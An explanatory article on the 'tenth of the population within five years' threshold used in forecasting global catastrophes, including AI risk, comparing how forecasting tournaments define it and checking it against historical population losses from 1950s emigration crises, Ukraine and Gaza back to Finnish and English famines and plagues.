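# How often regions have lost a tenth of their population in five years, and what that implies for AI risk thresholds

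## What does "a tenth of the population in five years" measure, and who uses it?

Under the tenth-in-five-years threshold, a disaster counts as a global catastrophe if a population loses at least 10% of its people within five years. For the world's population of about 8.3 billion, that means a loss of about 830 million people. Forecasters use the threshold for pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) when they want to estimate the probability of an enormous disaster that leaves most of humanity alive. It is well below the threshold for an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

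A population can lose people because they die, because they move away, or because too few children are born to replace the dead. Since 2016, the people who use a threshold of a tenth have not all meant the same thing by it. Depending on the definition, reaching the threshold in today's world would take from about half a billion to 1.2 billion extra deaths.

### How the wording changed

The threshold of a tenth of the population came before the five-year limit. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report from the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, is about which risks threaten the whole world and who should manage them. Its definition, as quoted by ScienceAlert, covers anything that would kill roughly one person in ten worldwide "or have a comparable impact", so it includes disasters that kill fewer people but do as much damage in some other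 way. The definition sets no time limit for the deaths. Gizmodo reported that any of the catastrophes could happen within the next five years, but that is how far ahead the report looked, not how fast people would have to die.

In 2018, a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities for future events, included a time limit. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asked about a fall "during any period of 5 years". It belongs to the site's Ragnarök series, named after the end of the world in Norse myth. Read literally, the question concerns the number of people alive, which can only fall if deaths exceed births.

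The same author, Tamay, later described the forecasts differently. *A Global Catastrophe This Century* describes a catastrophe as the "loss of at least 10% of the human population" in five years or less, and puts it at 40 or more times the death toll of COVID-19. That comparison only makes sense if "loss" means deaths. A tenth of roughly 8 billion people is 800 million, and a fortieth of that is 20 million, which is a count of pandemic deaths that doesn't include births. The threshold had therefore changed from a fall in population to a death toll, and in today's world the two differ by about 350 million deaths.

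The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined a catastrophe by deaths. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the definition as an event "causing the death of at least 10% of humans alive at the beginning", with a window of five years. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, record a looser spoken version from the institute's research director, in which a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Neither version counts births, so a baby boom could not offset the deaths. The written version is stricter because the event must cause the deaths and only people alive at the start count, which excludes a child born in year two who dies in year four.

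### How the tournament worked

The XPT matters here because it applied the threshold to a large, carefully collected set of forecasts, including some about AI. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions that resolved within a couple of years. The other 80 were experts, whom the institute recruited by advertising and by approaching research labs, university departments and organisations working on existential risk. This recruitment affected who took part, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

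Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. The organisers then put them into teams to debate the questions. Each team wrote a shared page giving the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower numbers, along with the main points of disagreement. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that won't be resolved until 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute instead gave bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, as described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It is unclear whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at forecasting the century, and the institute presented this as something to test. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability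 forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either experts or superforecasters towards the other group. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%.

The organisers handled pathogens separately because they worried that written arguments about how a disease might kill a tenth of humanity could help someone cause it. They asked for those probabilities only in surveys before and after the tournament, and didn't ask for reasons. In the tournament itself, participants instead forecast the chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of people in five years. The later survey reached 73 superforecasters but only seven specialists in biological risk, as Williams notes, which is weak support for an expert median.

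### The balancing equation

Demographers keep track of a population with one identity:

$$P_{\text{end}} = P_{\text{start}} + B - D + M$$

Here $P$ is the number of residents, $B$ and $D$ are the births and deaths during the period, and $M$ is net migration, which is arrivals minus departures. Births minus deaths is called natural increase. If the right-hand side is less than $P_{\text{start}}$, there is a net population decline.

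For the whole world $M$ is zero, since nobody leaves. For a region, meaning here a country, a province or a group of countries, $M$ can outweigh births and deaths. Take a region of 10 million people with 1.5 million births and 1 million deaths over five years. If 1.5 million residents emigrate, the population falls by a tenth, to 9 million, with no more deaths than usual. If instead an epidemic kills an extra 1.2 million people and 400,000 newcomers move in, the population falls by only 3%, even though the region has lost 12% of its people to disease.

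The usual measure of deaths relative to population is the crude death rate, the number of deaths per 1,000 people in a year. "Crude" means the rate isn't adjusted for age, so a healthy country with many pensioners can have a higher rate than a poor country with many children.

### Three readings of the same sentence

In round figures, the world now has 8.3 billion people, 132 million births a year and 62 million deaths a year, which gives a crude death rate of about 7.5 per 1,000. The death figure is plausible because it falls between two World Health Organization counts given by Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia: 56.7 million in 2016 and about 68 million in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. An error of a few million deaths a year would barely change what follows.

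Suppose first that every death counts, whatever its cause. In five ordinary years 310 million people die anyway, so a crisis has to add only the difference:

$$830 - 5 \times 62 = 520 \text{ million}$$

Those 520 million are excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the crisis. If all deaths counted, much of human history would qualify as a continuous catastrophe. In a population of stable size without migration, the crude death rate is one divided by life expectancy. Where people live 30 years on average, about 33 in every 1,000 die each year, so roughly 17% of the population dies every five years in normal times.

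Counting only the deaths that the event causes removes that problem and is the natural reading of the XPT's wording. The toll, the estimated number of people an event killed, then has to reach the full 830 million. The toll can still exceed the number of excess deaths, because a disease that kills mainly the old will kill some people who would have died within the five years anyway. If that were true of 100 million of the 830 million victims, the toll would meet the threshold but excess deaths would be 730 million. This difference matters for historical comparisons because historians often have no record of causes of death and have to infer a toll from how far burials rose above their usual level.

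The third reading is the literal sense of the 2018 Metaculus title, a net decline of a tenth. Natural increase now works against the threshold. With 132 million births and 62 million ordinary deaths a year, the world gains 350 million people in five years, and a crisis has to wipe out that gain before the population starts to shrink:

$$830 + 5 \times (132 - 62) = 1{,}180 \text{ million}$$

That is 14% of everyone alive. The calculation implausibly assumes that couples would keep having children at the normal rate through the worst disaster in history. A net measure counts a birth that doesn't happen the same as a death, so if births fell by half, the required number of extra deaths would drop to 850 million, close to the second reading.

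The second reading is the right one for comparing forecasts about AI with the past, because it is closest to the wording the XPT's participants were given. It is harder to check than the third, though. Headcounts at two dates give the net change directly, but a death toll requires working out how many of the missing people died, and of what.

### Could low birth rates do it alone?

A net decline of a tenth in five years is a steady fall of about 2.1% a year, since

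$$0.9^{1/5} \approx 0.979.$$

Low fertility alone cannot soon cut the world's population by a tenth in five years. If no children were born for five years, ordinary deaths of 62 million a year would shrink the population by only 3.7%. To lose a tenth in that time, a region with no births or migration would need a crude death rate of about 21 per 1,000 a year, nearly three times the current world rate.

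Over a century or so the answer changes. Suppose women have 1.1 children each on average, for generation after generation. Replacing a population takes about 2.1, so each generation is a little over half the size of the one before. If mothers are about 30 on average when they give birth, that halving plays out over 30 years:

$$\left(\frac{1.1}{2.1}\right)^{1/30} \approx 0.979$$

This is the same 2.1% a year. The decline would take many decades to set in, because the large generations already alive have to grow old first. After that, the population would lose a tenth every five years without a mortality crisis (a short period in which deaths rise far above normal). If nearly everyone lived to about 80, such a society would have around 5 births and 26 deaths per 1,000 people each year, with almost all of the deaths from old age. It would permanently satisfy the net reading. It would also satisfy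 the all-deaths reading, since 26 deaths per 1,000 a year adds up to more than a tenth in five years. Only the reading that requires a cause would exclude it, which is another point in favour of that reading.

### Why a tenth, and why five years?

The 10% threshold looks like a convention. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a precise cut-off "may not be possible or meaningful to define", and other researchers have chosen different thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the foundation's 10% with a proposal by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, two early writers on these risks, under which 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would be enough. Ten million is about an eightieth of 830 million, a tenth of the world's population, and COVID-19 would easily meet that lower threshold. *Analyzing the historical rate of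 catastrophes* starts from events that killed 1% of the world within a decade. Raising the threshold to 10% there cuts the base rate, the number of such events per year in the past, by a factor of ten.

A definition of catastrophe can also omit a number. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US research organisation RAND, refers to incidents that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale". This wording suits an official who must decide what to prepare for, but it suits a forecaster badly, because two people can watch the same disaster and disagree about whether it met the definition. Public discussion of AI already has this problem with "p(doom)", a person's guess at the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who quote such a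 figure mean literal extinction, while others include outcomes short of it.

A tenth is a practical threshold because it is far above the losses of any ordinary bad year and far below extinction, which the XPT defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. It is also a share rather than a fixed number of deaths, so the same rule can apply to a medieval province and to the modern world.

The threshold also needs a time limit, because everyone dies eventually. At present rates, deaths from ordinary causes add up to a tenth of the world's population about every 13 years. Five years is long enough to cover a pandemic that comes in waves, or a war and the hunger that follows it, and short enough for people to recognise it as one event.

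The drawback of the five-year limit is that it excludes slow disasters, however large they are. The XPT's organisers did not ask how likely climate change was to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Experts had advised them that its effects would come too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity in five years, and had also rated extinction from it as extremely unlikely. The second reason might have justified omitting the question about extinction, but the question about catastrophe was omitted because of the five-year limit. A process that killed an extra 80 million people every year for 20 years would kill 1.6 billion, nearly twice the threshold. Yet no five-year period would contain more than 400 million of those deaths, and the process would not count on any of the three readings.

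The organisers' follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together worried and sceptical forecasters and looked beyond the number of deaths. Its longer-term outcomes included very low self-reported well-being, as well as extinction and major falls in population. Including well-being partly restores the "comparable impact" in the 2016 definition, but well-being is harder to measure than deaths.

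When the five years begin also matters. Metaculus forecasters had to consider any five-year period, a sliding window that can start on whatever date makes the loss largest. Population tables often use fixed windows instead, such as 1990 to 1995 and 1995 to 2000. A country that lost 12% of its people between 1993 and 1997, half before the start of 1995 and half after, would meet the threshold with a sliding window. The fixed table would show two losses of about 6%, neither of which meets it.

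## How often has a country's population fallen by a tenth in five years since 1950?

Since 1950, a country's population has rarely fallen by a tenth in five years, and when it has, it was usually because people left. In the US Census Bureau's estimates for 1950 to 2015, the population fell by 10% or more in 21 of roughly 2,900 country-windows, or about 0.7%. A country-window is one country or territory over one fixed five-year window, such as Rwanda from 1990 to 1995. All 21 declines are net, so they reflect births and migration as well as deaths.

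This first tally omits places alphabetically after Uruguay for the years 1985 to 2015. At the average rate, those missing country-windows, about 60 in all, would add less than half a case.

The size of the place matters more. Only 12 of the 21 falls happened in places with more than 100,000 people. About 200 of the 237 countries and areas in the United Nations' population series are that large today, so they account for roughly 2,500 of the country-windows and have a rate of about 0.5%. The rate for smaller places is a little over 2%. In a territory of a few thousand people, a single local event can cause such a fall. A volcano that began erupting in 1995 drove most residents away from the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which still had only about 4,400 people in 2023.

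### What caused the falls in the larger places

| Place | Window | Main reasons for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Palestine | 1965–70 | Flight during and after the 1967 war |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1970–75 | Flight from the dictatorship of Francisco Macías Nguema, and political killings |
| Timor-Leste | 1975–80 | Killing and famine after Indonesia's invasion |
| Afghanistan | 1980–85 | Flight to Pakistan and Iran after the Soviet invasion |
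| Armenia | 1990–95 | Emigration during an economic collapse |
| Bosnia | 1990–95 | Flight from war, and war deaths |
| Kuwait | 1990–95 | Departure of foreign residents after Iraq's invasion |
| Liberia | 1990–95 | Flight from civil war, and war deaths |
| Rwanda | 1990–95 | Flight, and the genocide of 1994 |
| Timor-Leste | 1995–2000 | Flight and deportation around the 1999 independence vote |
| Kosovo | 1995–2000 | Expulsion, flight and emigration |
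| Syria | 2010–15 | Flight from civil war |

In ten of the twelve cases, people leaving the country explains most of the fall. Rwanda's fall was a mixture of deaths and departures, and Timor-Leste in 1975–80 is the only case where deaths clearly dominated. Deaths have therefore pushed a sizeable country's net population down by a tenth in only one or two of about 2,500 combinations of country and fixed five-year window, or less than 0.1%.

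Kuwait's population fell by at least a tenth, though only a tiny share of its people died there. Foreign workers and their families made up more than half of its residents when Iraq invaded in August 1990. Many fled, and after the war Kuwait kept out most of the several hundred thousand Palestinians who had lived there. Kuwait is on the list partly because of timing. The 1990 estimate is for mid-year, a month before the invasion, so the five-year window starts with the population near its peak.

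Syria had around 22 million people before its civil war began in 2011. By the end of 2015, more than four million had become refugees abroad. Estimates of the number killed by then range from about 250,000 to 470,000, or roughly 1% to 2% of the pre-war population. Without the refugees' departure, these deaths would have left Syria far below the 10% threshold.

The result also depends on which countries the region includes. If it includes Turkey, Lebanon, Jordan and Iraq as well as Syria, most Syrian refugees stayed within the region, so their flight did not change its total population. The same is true of Afghan refugees if the region includes Pakistan and Iran. This limits what we can infer from these cases about the risk to the whole world, because flight between countries doesn't change the world's population.

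Rwanda is the most instructive case. It had about 7 million people in 1990, and before the genocide births exceeded ordinary deaths by something like 800,000. Take 700,000 as a middling figure for the killing. About 2 million people then fled the country in mid-1994, while perhaps 700,000 earlier exiles came back. In millions:

$$7.0 + 0.8 - 0.7 - 2.0 + 0.7 = 5.8$$

That is a net fall of about 17%. The inputs are very round figures, so the exact result is unreliable, but they show that the fall depends on migration. Without the two migration terms, Rwanda would end the window with 7.1 million people, slightly more than it started with, and a genocide that killed about a tenth of the country would not appear in the table. Most of the refugees returned in 1996 and 1997, and Rwanda's censuses show growth from about 7.2 million people in 1991 to 8.1 million in 2002.

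### The cases come in clusters

Five of the twelve falls belong to a single window, 1990 to 1995, while the three windows between 1950 and 1965 have none. If such falls struck independently at a constant rate, an average window would have 12/13, or about 0.92 of them. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare independent events, then gives the chance of five or more in one particular window:

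$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{e^{-0.92}\,0.92^k}{k!} \approx 0.0026$$

The chance that at least one of the thirteen windows would contain five or more is about 3%, so the clustering is probably real. The break-up of communist federations explains part of it. Armenia's collapse and the Bosnian war both followed such a break-up, as did the later war in Kosovo. But the declines in Kuwait, Liberia and Rwanda had mostly separate causes, and some of the clustering may still be luck.

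This makes the 0.7% a poor forecast for any particular five years. It is an average over quiet decades and one very bad half-decade.

### Ukraine and the years since 2015

The UN's *World Population Prospects* is the natural series for extending the count. Our World in Data's *Population, total* (2024) republishes it for 1950 to 2023. The UN Population Division still lists the 2024 edition as its flagship report, so the 2020–2025 window must end with a projection.

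Ukraine's population fell by more than a tenth within five years. The UN estimates it at 41.0 million in July 2022 and 37.7 million in July 2023, a fall of 8.1% in one year and the largest of any country or territory. But millions had already left by July 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Estimates for the years just before the invasion are around 44 million, which makes the fall about 14%. Any starting population above 41.9 million would give a fall of at least a tenth. The UN total includes Crimea and the other areas under Russian occupation, so the fall isn't a result of lost territory.

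Ukraine's 14% fall amounts to about 6 million people, far more than any serious estimate of Ukrainian war deaths. Deaths already exceeded births before the war, which accounts for some of the decline, but this is another case of flight, since most of the 6 million are living in other countries.

Lebanon probably belongs on the list too. UN estimates show its population falling from roughly 6.4 million in 2015 to 5.7 million in 2020, apparently because Syrian refugees moved on and Lebanese people emigrated. If so, Syria's war contributed to both Syria's entry and Lebanon's.

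Venezuela came close to losing a tenth of its population. More than 7 million Venezuelans live abroad, and most of them left after 2015. But births replaced many of them, and the UN estimates that the country's population fell by only 7%, from about 30.5 million in 2015 to 28.3 million in 2023.

Other candidates are places shrinking by more than 2.1% a year, a rate that adds up to a tenth if it continues for five years. Between July 2022 and July 2023, only six of the 237 shrank that fast: Ukraine, Saint Martin, the Cook Islands, the Marshall Islands, Hungary and Guadeloupe. Four of these are small island territories or states. Hungary's 2.8% fall is unusual for a country at peace, and may be related to Ukrainian refugees who arrived in 2022 and then moved on. One year is too short to show that any of the five besides Ukraine will lose a tenth, but it suggests that no other large country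 is currently losing people as fast as Ukraine.

### How a five-year table hides deaths

China's population grows in every five-year window, including those that contain the famine of 1959–61, which killed tens of millions of people. Official year-end totals fell by 2%, from 672 million in 1959 to 659 million in 1961. But a table with fixed windows omits both years and lists 615 million for 1955, 662 million for 1960 and 725 million for 1965, so the population rises by 8% in one window and 10% in the next. The famine is split between these two windows, and growth before and after it was larger than the loss.

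A sliding window could start from the peak in 1959, but a window of exactly five years would still show no decline, because China's population had more than recovered by 1964. The dip appears only if the window can be shorter. The difference between "exactly five years" and "up to five years" can be large in a country that is growing fast.

Suppose a disaster suddenly removes a share $L$ of the population, and that apart from this the population grows at a rate $g$ every year. For the net fall to be at least a tenth after a full five years,

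$$(1-L)(1+g)^5 \le 0.9, \quad\text{so}\quad L \ge 1 - \frac{0.9}{(1+g)^5}.$$

At 3% growth a year, $L$ has to be at least 22%. If shorter periods count, a sudden loss of 10% is enough at any growth rate.

A net count of population is least sensitive to sudden losses in poor, fast-growing countries, which is also where most of the famines and civil wars since 1950 have happened. According to the UN's latest growth figures, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with 106 million people, grew by 3.3% in the year to July 2023. It would have to lose about 25 million people at once to be down by a tenth five years later. Japan has 124 million people and, by the same figures, is shrinking by 0.5% a year, so losing just under 10 million at once would be enough.

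If a new five-year window begins every year, a sudden loss in 1994 falls inside five of these sliding windows, so a count of windows can include the same disaster up to five times. It is better to merge overlapping windows and count events. This gives a number of events per country per year, which is not directly comparable with the figure of 0.7% of fixed windows.

Cambodia shows what births can do even when a window fits the crisis well. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement behind the mass killings there, ruled from April 1975 to January 1979, almost entirely inside the 1975–80 window. Yet in the Census Bureau's figures the population falls by only 8%, and Cambodia misses the list. Suppose that births in those five years came to 12% of the starting population, and that 8% would have died in normal times. Extra deaths and net departures must then add up to 12%:

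$$12 - 8 - 12 = -8$$

The assumed birth and death rates are illustrative, but with any plausible rates, the crisis removed more of the population than the net figure indicates.

A further difficulty is that most of the figures in a five-year table are estimates, not headcounts. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects* uses 1,910 censuses for its 237 countries and areas, which is about one per place every nine years since 1950. Between censuses, demographers estimate the population from what they know about births, deaths and migration, and in a war they often know very little. Cambodia, for example, held no full census between 1962 and 1998.

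A crisis can therefore end up in the wrong window, or look like several years of gentle decline. Armenia is probably the least certain of the twelve cases for this reason. Its 1989 and 2001 censuses show that the country lost a lot of people, but many emigrants left without telling the authorities, so deciding how much of the loss occurred in 1990–95 is partly a matter of judgement. The 2024 edition also drew on 79 more censuses than the 2022 edition, and new data of this kind can change old estimates as well as recent ones. A country recorded as losing 9.8% of its population in one edition could be recorded as losing 10.3% in the next, and so cross the 10% threshold.

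The number of cases also depends on who counts as a resident. The UN counts the "de facto" population, the people present in a country on 1 July, so refugees are subtracted from their own country's total when they leave and added to the total of the country that takes them in. Counting citizens wherever they live would remove most of the cases in the table above.

### Gaza from October 2023 to the end of 2025

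Gaza presents most of these difficulties at once. The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics, in *The status of the Palestinian people at the end of 2025* (2025), reports that the population fell by about 254,000, or 10.6%, to 2.13 million. If that figure is accurate, Gaza met the net version of the threshold in a little over two years.

The war in Gaza killed an estimated 5% of the pre-war population in its first two years, about half of the one-tenth threshold. The Gaza health ministry had registered around 67,160 deaths from injuries by October 2025. This count is certainly too low, because the war had wrecked the offices that register deaths and left thousands of bodies under rubble. In *The scale of Gaza's population losses after two years of war*, Acosta, Alburez-Gutierrez and colleagues combined the available death records with information about the population exposed to the fighting,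 and accounted for the uncertainty of each source. They estimate that about 115,000 people died violently in the first two years, with a range of 104,000 to 129,000. Their central estimate is 1.7 times the registered number.

They also estimate that life expectancy at birth was 29.5 years in the first year of the war, compared with an expected 77 without the war, and 40.4 in the second year. Each figure is how long people would live on average if that year's death rates continued permanently, so it measures how intense the killing was that year and doesn't predict how long a baby born in Gaza will live.

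About 100,000 people left Gaza, which leaves 154,000 of the 254,000 to explain. Births also fell sharply, which Acosta and colleagues attribute to malnutrition and psychological trauma. If 115,000 people died violently, missing births and extra deaths from hunger and disease would account for the other 39,000 or so. However, the statistics bureau cites the ministry's recorded toll, which had reached 70,942 by the end of December 2025, along with nearly 11,000 missing people. Those figures would leave about 72,000. The bureau doesn't give its own breakdown, so either is possible, but the second is probably closer to how it reached its total.

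A bigger problem with the 10.6% is the starting population. A fall of 254,000 to 2.13 million implies that it was about 2.38 million, but the same release gives approximately 2.2 million people living in Gaza on the eve of the war, and Acosta and colleagues use around 2.1 million. The choice of starting population greatly affects the net change but hardly affects the death rate.

| Pre-war population | Net change to 2.13 million | Violent deaths as a share of the population |
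|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million | up 1% | 5.5% (5.0–6.1%) |
| 2.2 million | down 3% | 5.2% (4.7–5.9%) |
| 2.38 million | down 10.6% | 4.8% (4.4–5.4%) |

The 2.38 million is most likely a projection of how many people would have lived in Gaza at the end of 2025 without the war. The bureau compares the current population with "pre-aggression population estimates", which could mean such a projection. The figure is also roughly consistent with growth of 3% a year from 2.2 million, which would have given Gaza about 2.35 million people by then. If so, the 10.6% is a shortfall against an expected population, and the actual fall in the number of residents was closer to 3%. A shortfall is a good measure of damage, and arguably a better one than the net change, since births don't cancel out deaths. But the other cases use a different measure, so this figure doesn't justify adding Gaza to the list.

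Even the 3% is uncertain, because rounding the pre-war population to 2.2 million could move the result by a couple of percentage points either way. If the figures are exact, the population fell by only 70,000 despite 115,000 violent deaths and 100,000 departures, so births must have exceeded other deaths by 145,000. That is about 2.9% of the population a year, which is close to Gaza's growth rate before the war and hard to reconcile with a sharp fall in births. Either the pre-war population was somewhat above 2.2 million, or the current one is below 2.13 million, or both.

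The loss would not appear in a table with widely spaced dates. The statistics bureau's later *Press Release on the 78th Annual Commemoration of the Palestinian Nakba* (2026), which marks the mass displacement of Palestinians in 1948, puts Gaza's population at 1.9 million in 2017 and 2.1 million in 2025. The UN's country list combines Gaza with the West Bank. A loss of 254,000 is less than 5% of that combined population, and any growth in the West Bank would make the net loss smaller.

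Gaza is about halfway to losing a tenth of its population if only deaths caused by the event count, which is the reading that best fits the forecasting tournament. Its pre-war population was 2.2 million, so the toll would have to reach 220,000 by October 2028, five years after the war began. The estimate of 115,000 violent deaths leaves out people who died of hunger, untreated illness and disease because of the war, so the full toll is higher. Recorded killings have slowed since the ceasefire of October 2025. The ministry's count for Gaza rose by about 1,700 between the end of December 2025 and the end of April 2026, to 72,601, though some of the increase may be earlier deaths that officials recorded late.

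## How often did regions lose a tenth of their people before 1950?

England, Sweden, France and Finland have some of the world's longest population series, which add up to about eleven centuries of data before 1950. In that time, only Finland clearly lost a tenth of its people within five years, during a famine in the 1690s. Elsewhere, plague killed about a third of the people in northern Italy in 1629–30 and about a third in the south in 1656–57. Iceland, with some 50,000 people, lost a tenth at least twice in the eighteenth century.

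Counting population falls of at least a tenth in places with unbroken population series gives a frequency per region-century, meaning one region over a hundred years. A list of famous disasters cannot give a frequency because it leaves out the places and years without a disaster. Few places have unbroken series. *A Bayesian Reconstruction of a Historical Population in Finland, 1647–1850* (Voutilainen, Helske and Högmander, 2020) lists England from 1541, Portugal from the early 1500s, northern Italy, Sweden and Germany from the mid-1600s, and Norway, Iceland and France from the 1700s.

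Those starting dates make large losses look rarer than they were. The north Italian series begins a couple of decades after the plague of 1629–30, and the German one begins around the end of the Thirty Years' War, which badly depopulated the country. Disasters also destroy records, as when many Finnish church archives disappeared during the Russian occupation of 1713–21.

Populations grew more slowly before 1950 than they have since, so growth made up for less of a sudden loss. At growth of 0.25% a year, a sudden loss of 11% is enough to leave a population a tenth smaller five years later.

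### The long series

England had no census before 1801. Estimates of its earlier population rest on baptisms and burials that volunteers counted in the registers of 404 parishes, about 4% of all English parishes (Oeppen 2024, *What was the size of the English population before the first census*). The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield scaled these counts up to national births and deaths, with additions for religious dissenters and for London, which had no parish in the sample. Researchers tested the method on Sweden, using only births, deaths and the 1901 census. The results closely matched Sweden's censuses back to 1751.

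The worst five years in the English series are 1556 to 1561, when influenza and other fevers followed bad harvests. Wrigley and Schofield's total falls by 5.5%, from about 3.16 million to 2.98 million. Wrigley, Davies and colleagues later corrected the births and deaths and changed the method of projection (*Summary of quinquennial demographic data using revised aggregative data*, 2010), but the fall is still far below a tenth. Oeppen calls the effect of epidemics on England's population since 1541 "minor and transitory".

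The historian John Moore argues that far more people died in the 1550s. According to the summary of his book at Blackwell's, a bookseller, influenza and typhus may have killed as many as one person in four, which would easily meet the threshold. The lower figure has wider support, but it is least reliable for these years because fewer of the 404 parishes have usable registers that early, and a handful of parishes can suffer much more or much less in a crisis than the country as a whole.

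Sweden has good national statistics from the mid-eighteenth century. In its worst year, 1773, about 52 of every 1,000 people died, compared with about 27 in a normal year, which is an extra 2.5% of the population. No five-year period in the Swedish or French series comes close to a tenth of the population. The French series starts in 1740 and covers the Revolution and both world wars.

Finland is the exception. Voutilainen and colleagues estimate that its population fell by 20.6% in the famine winter of 1696–97, with a 95% interval of 14.8% to 26.8%. Their model smoothed the famine away unless they treated it separately, so they assumed in advance, based on earlier studies, that the population had dropped by 15% to 30%. Their average estimate of the drop between 1695 and 1697 was 22.5% before they fitted the model and 22% afterward. The parish registers therefore added little, so the interval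 is less informative than it looks, and the case for a loss above a tenth rests on the earlier studies.

The same series shows other Finnish crises in the 1670s, in 1709–10 and in the 1740s. The largest drop during the Great Northern War of 1700–21 was about 29,000 people, or some 7%, over more than a decade. The famine of 1675–79 may be a second case, but the records before the 1680s come from fewer than 50 parishes, too few to tell.

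### Measuring a crisis by its burials

For most of the past nobody knows how many people a place had. Priests recorded burials but rarely counted the living, so historians define a mortality crisis relative to normal deaths. The French demographer Jacques Dupâquier proposed an index that uses the ordinary variation between years as its unit:

$$I = \frac{D - M}{S}$$

Here $D$ is the number of deaths in the year, and $M$ and $S$ are the average and standard deviation of yearly deaths over the previous ten years. An index of 1 to 2 is a minor crisis, 2 to 4 is moderate, 4 to 8 is high, 8 to 16 is major, 16 to 32 is a "super crisis", and anything above 32 is a catastrophe.

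Drozd-Lipińska, Bartczak and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Demographic Crises and Evaluation of Their Intensity*, calculated the index for Kowal, a rural parish in Poland, from 1813 to 1909. The worst year was 1852, when cholera arrived and 334 people died, 210 of them in August. Over the previous ten years deaths had averaged 120.7, with a standard deviation of 31.7, so

$$I = \frac{334 - 120.7}{31.7} \approx 6.7.$$

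If 30 in every 1,000 parishioners died in a normal year, a typical rate for the time, Kowal had about 4,000 people, and the 213 extra deaths were 5.3% of its population. So a "high" crisis, the worst in almost a century, caused about half the deaths needed to reach the 10% threshold in one year.

From 1852 to 1856 Kowal had 984 deaths, about 380 more than normal. That excess was 9.5% of the assumed population of 4,000, just short of a tenth. The index does not show this loss, and it barely responds to a second disaster soon after a first. In 1855 the parish buried 191 people and baptised only 110, yet the index for that year was about 0.5, because the cholera deaths of 1852 had raised both $M$ and $S$.

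The same index can also represent very different losses. In Kowal, losing a tenth of the population in a single year would correspond to an index of about 12.6. In a whole country, where good years in some districts partly offset bad years in others, deaths might vary by only 3 per 1,000 people from year to year, so the same loss would correspond to an index of 33.

The Italian demographers Lorenzo Del Panta and Massimo Livi Bacci set their thresholds for small and great crises by asking whether a population can recover. According to Alfani (2011), in *Plague in Seventeenth Century Europe and the Decline of Italy*, a 50% rise in deaths is a small crisis because the children born that year will be too few to replace themselves later, even after the rush of marriages and births that usually follows. A 300% rise is a great crisis because all the generations under 15 together cannot make up the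 loss.

Multiplying these limits, which are proportional rises in deaths, by the normal death rate gives the share of the population lost. At 30 deaths per 1,000, a small crisis kills an extra 1.5% of the population and a great crisis 9%. At 33 per 1,000, a great crisis kills almost exactly a tenth. Del Panta and Livi Bacci reached this figure in a different way from the forecasters, which makes the 10% threshold a little more meaningful for pre-industrial societies than a round number would be.

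### The Finnish famine of 1866–68

Whether Finland's last great famine qualifies depends heavily on the measure and the size of the region. After several poor harvests, frost in early September 1867 destroyed well over half the grain in some districts. Voutilainen (2022), in *Income inequality and famine mortality*, reports that grain prices roughly doubled by the spring of 1868 while real wages fell by a quarter. *Mothers facing greater environmental adversity experience increased costs of reproduction*, a study of Finnish family histories, dates the countrywide excess deaths from February 1865 to May 1869, which fits within five years.

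Official totals fell from about 1.84 million people at the end of 1865 to 1.73 million at the end of 1868, a net decline of 6%. Most of the decline came in the last year, when the population shrank by 53 per 1,000, according to *Economic Fellowship* (1940), an article in the Nordic journal *Le Nord*. From 1865 to 1870, the net decline was only 4%, because the population had started growing again.

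Excess deaths were higher than the net decline. About 270,000 people died in the three years, 120,000 to 150,000 more than normal, depending on the baseline. That is 6.5% to 8% of the population. Voutilainen gives a loss of close to 10%, or as many as 200,000 people, but this includes children who were never born. Like the 10.6% for Gaza, it is a shortfall against an expected population. Finland therefore falls just short of the threshold whether one counts the net decline or the excess deaths.

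Many Finnish parishes lost at least a tenth of their people in the famine of the 1860s. Deaths were heaviest in the inland west and in North Karelia. Up to a fifth of the inhabitants died in the worst-hit parishes, while some neighbouring parishes had relatively few deaths. *The physics of large-scale food crises* (Richmond, Roehner and Wang, 2018) compared Finnish regions in 1868 and found that those with larger rises in deaths also tended to have larger drops in births, which widened the differences in population loss.

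### Why large regions rarely lose a tenth

A region's loss is the share of its people who live in affected places multiplied by the average loss in those places, so a small value for either can keep the total low.

Plague did not kill a tenth of England's people in any five years of the seventeenth century, because it never reached enough of the country at once. A typical outbreak killed 10% to 12% of an infected community, so nearly every parish would have had to catch it within the same five years for the country to lose a tenth. In Devon, 43% of parishes went from 1565 to 1666 without a plague that doubled their burials. London caught it repeatedly, but migrants from the healthy countryside refilled the city, which roughly tripled in size over the seventeenth century.

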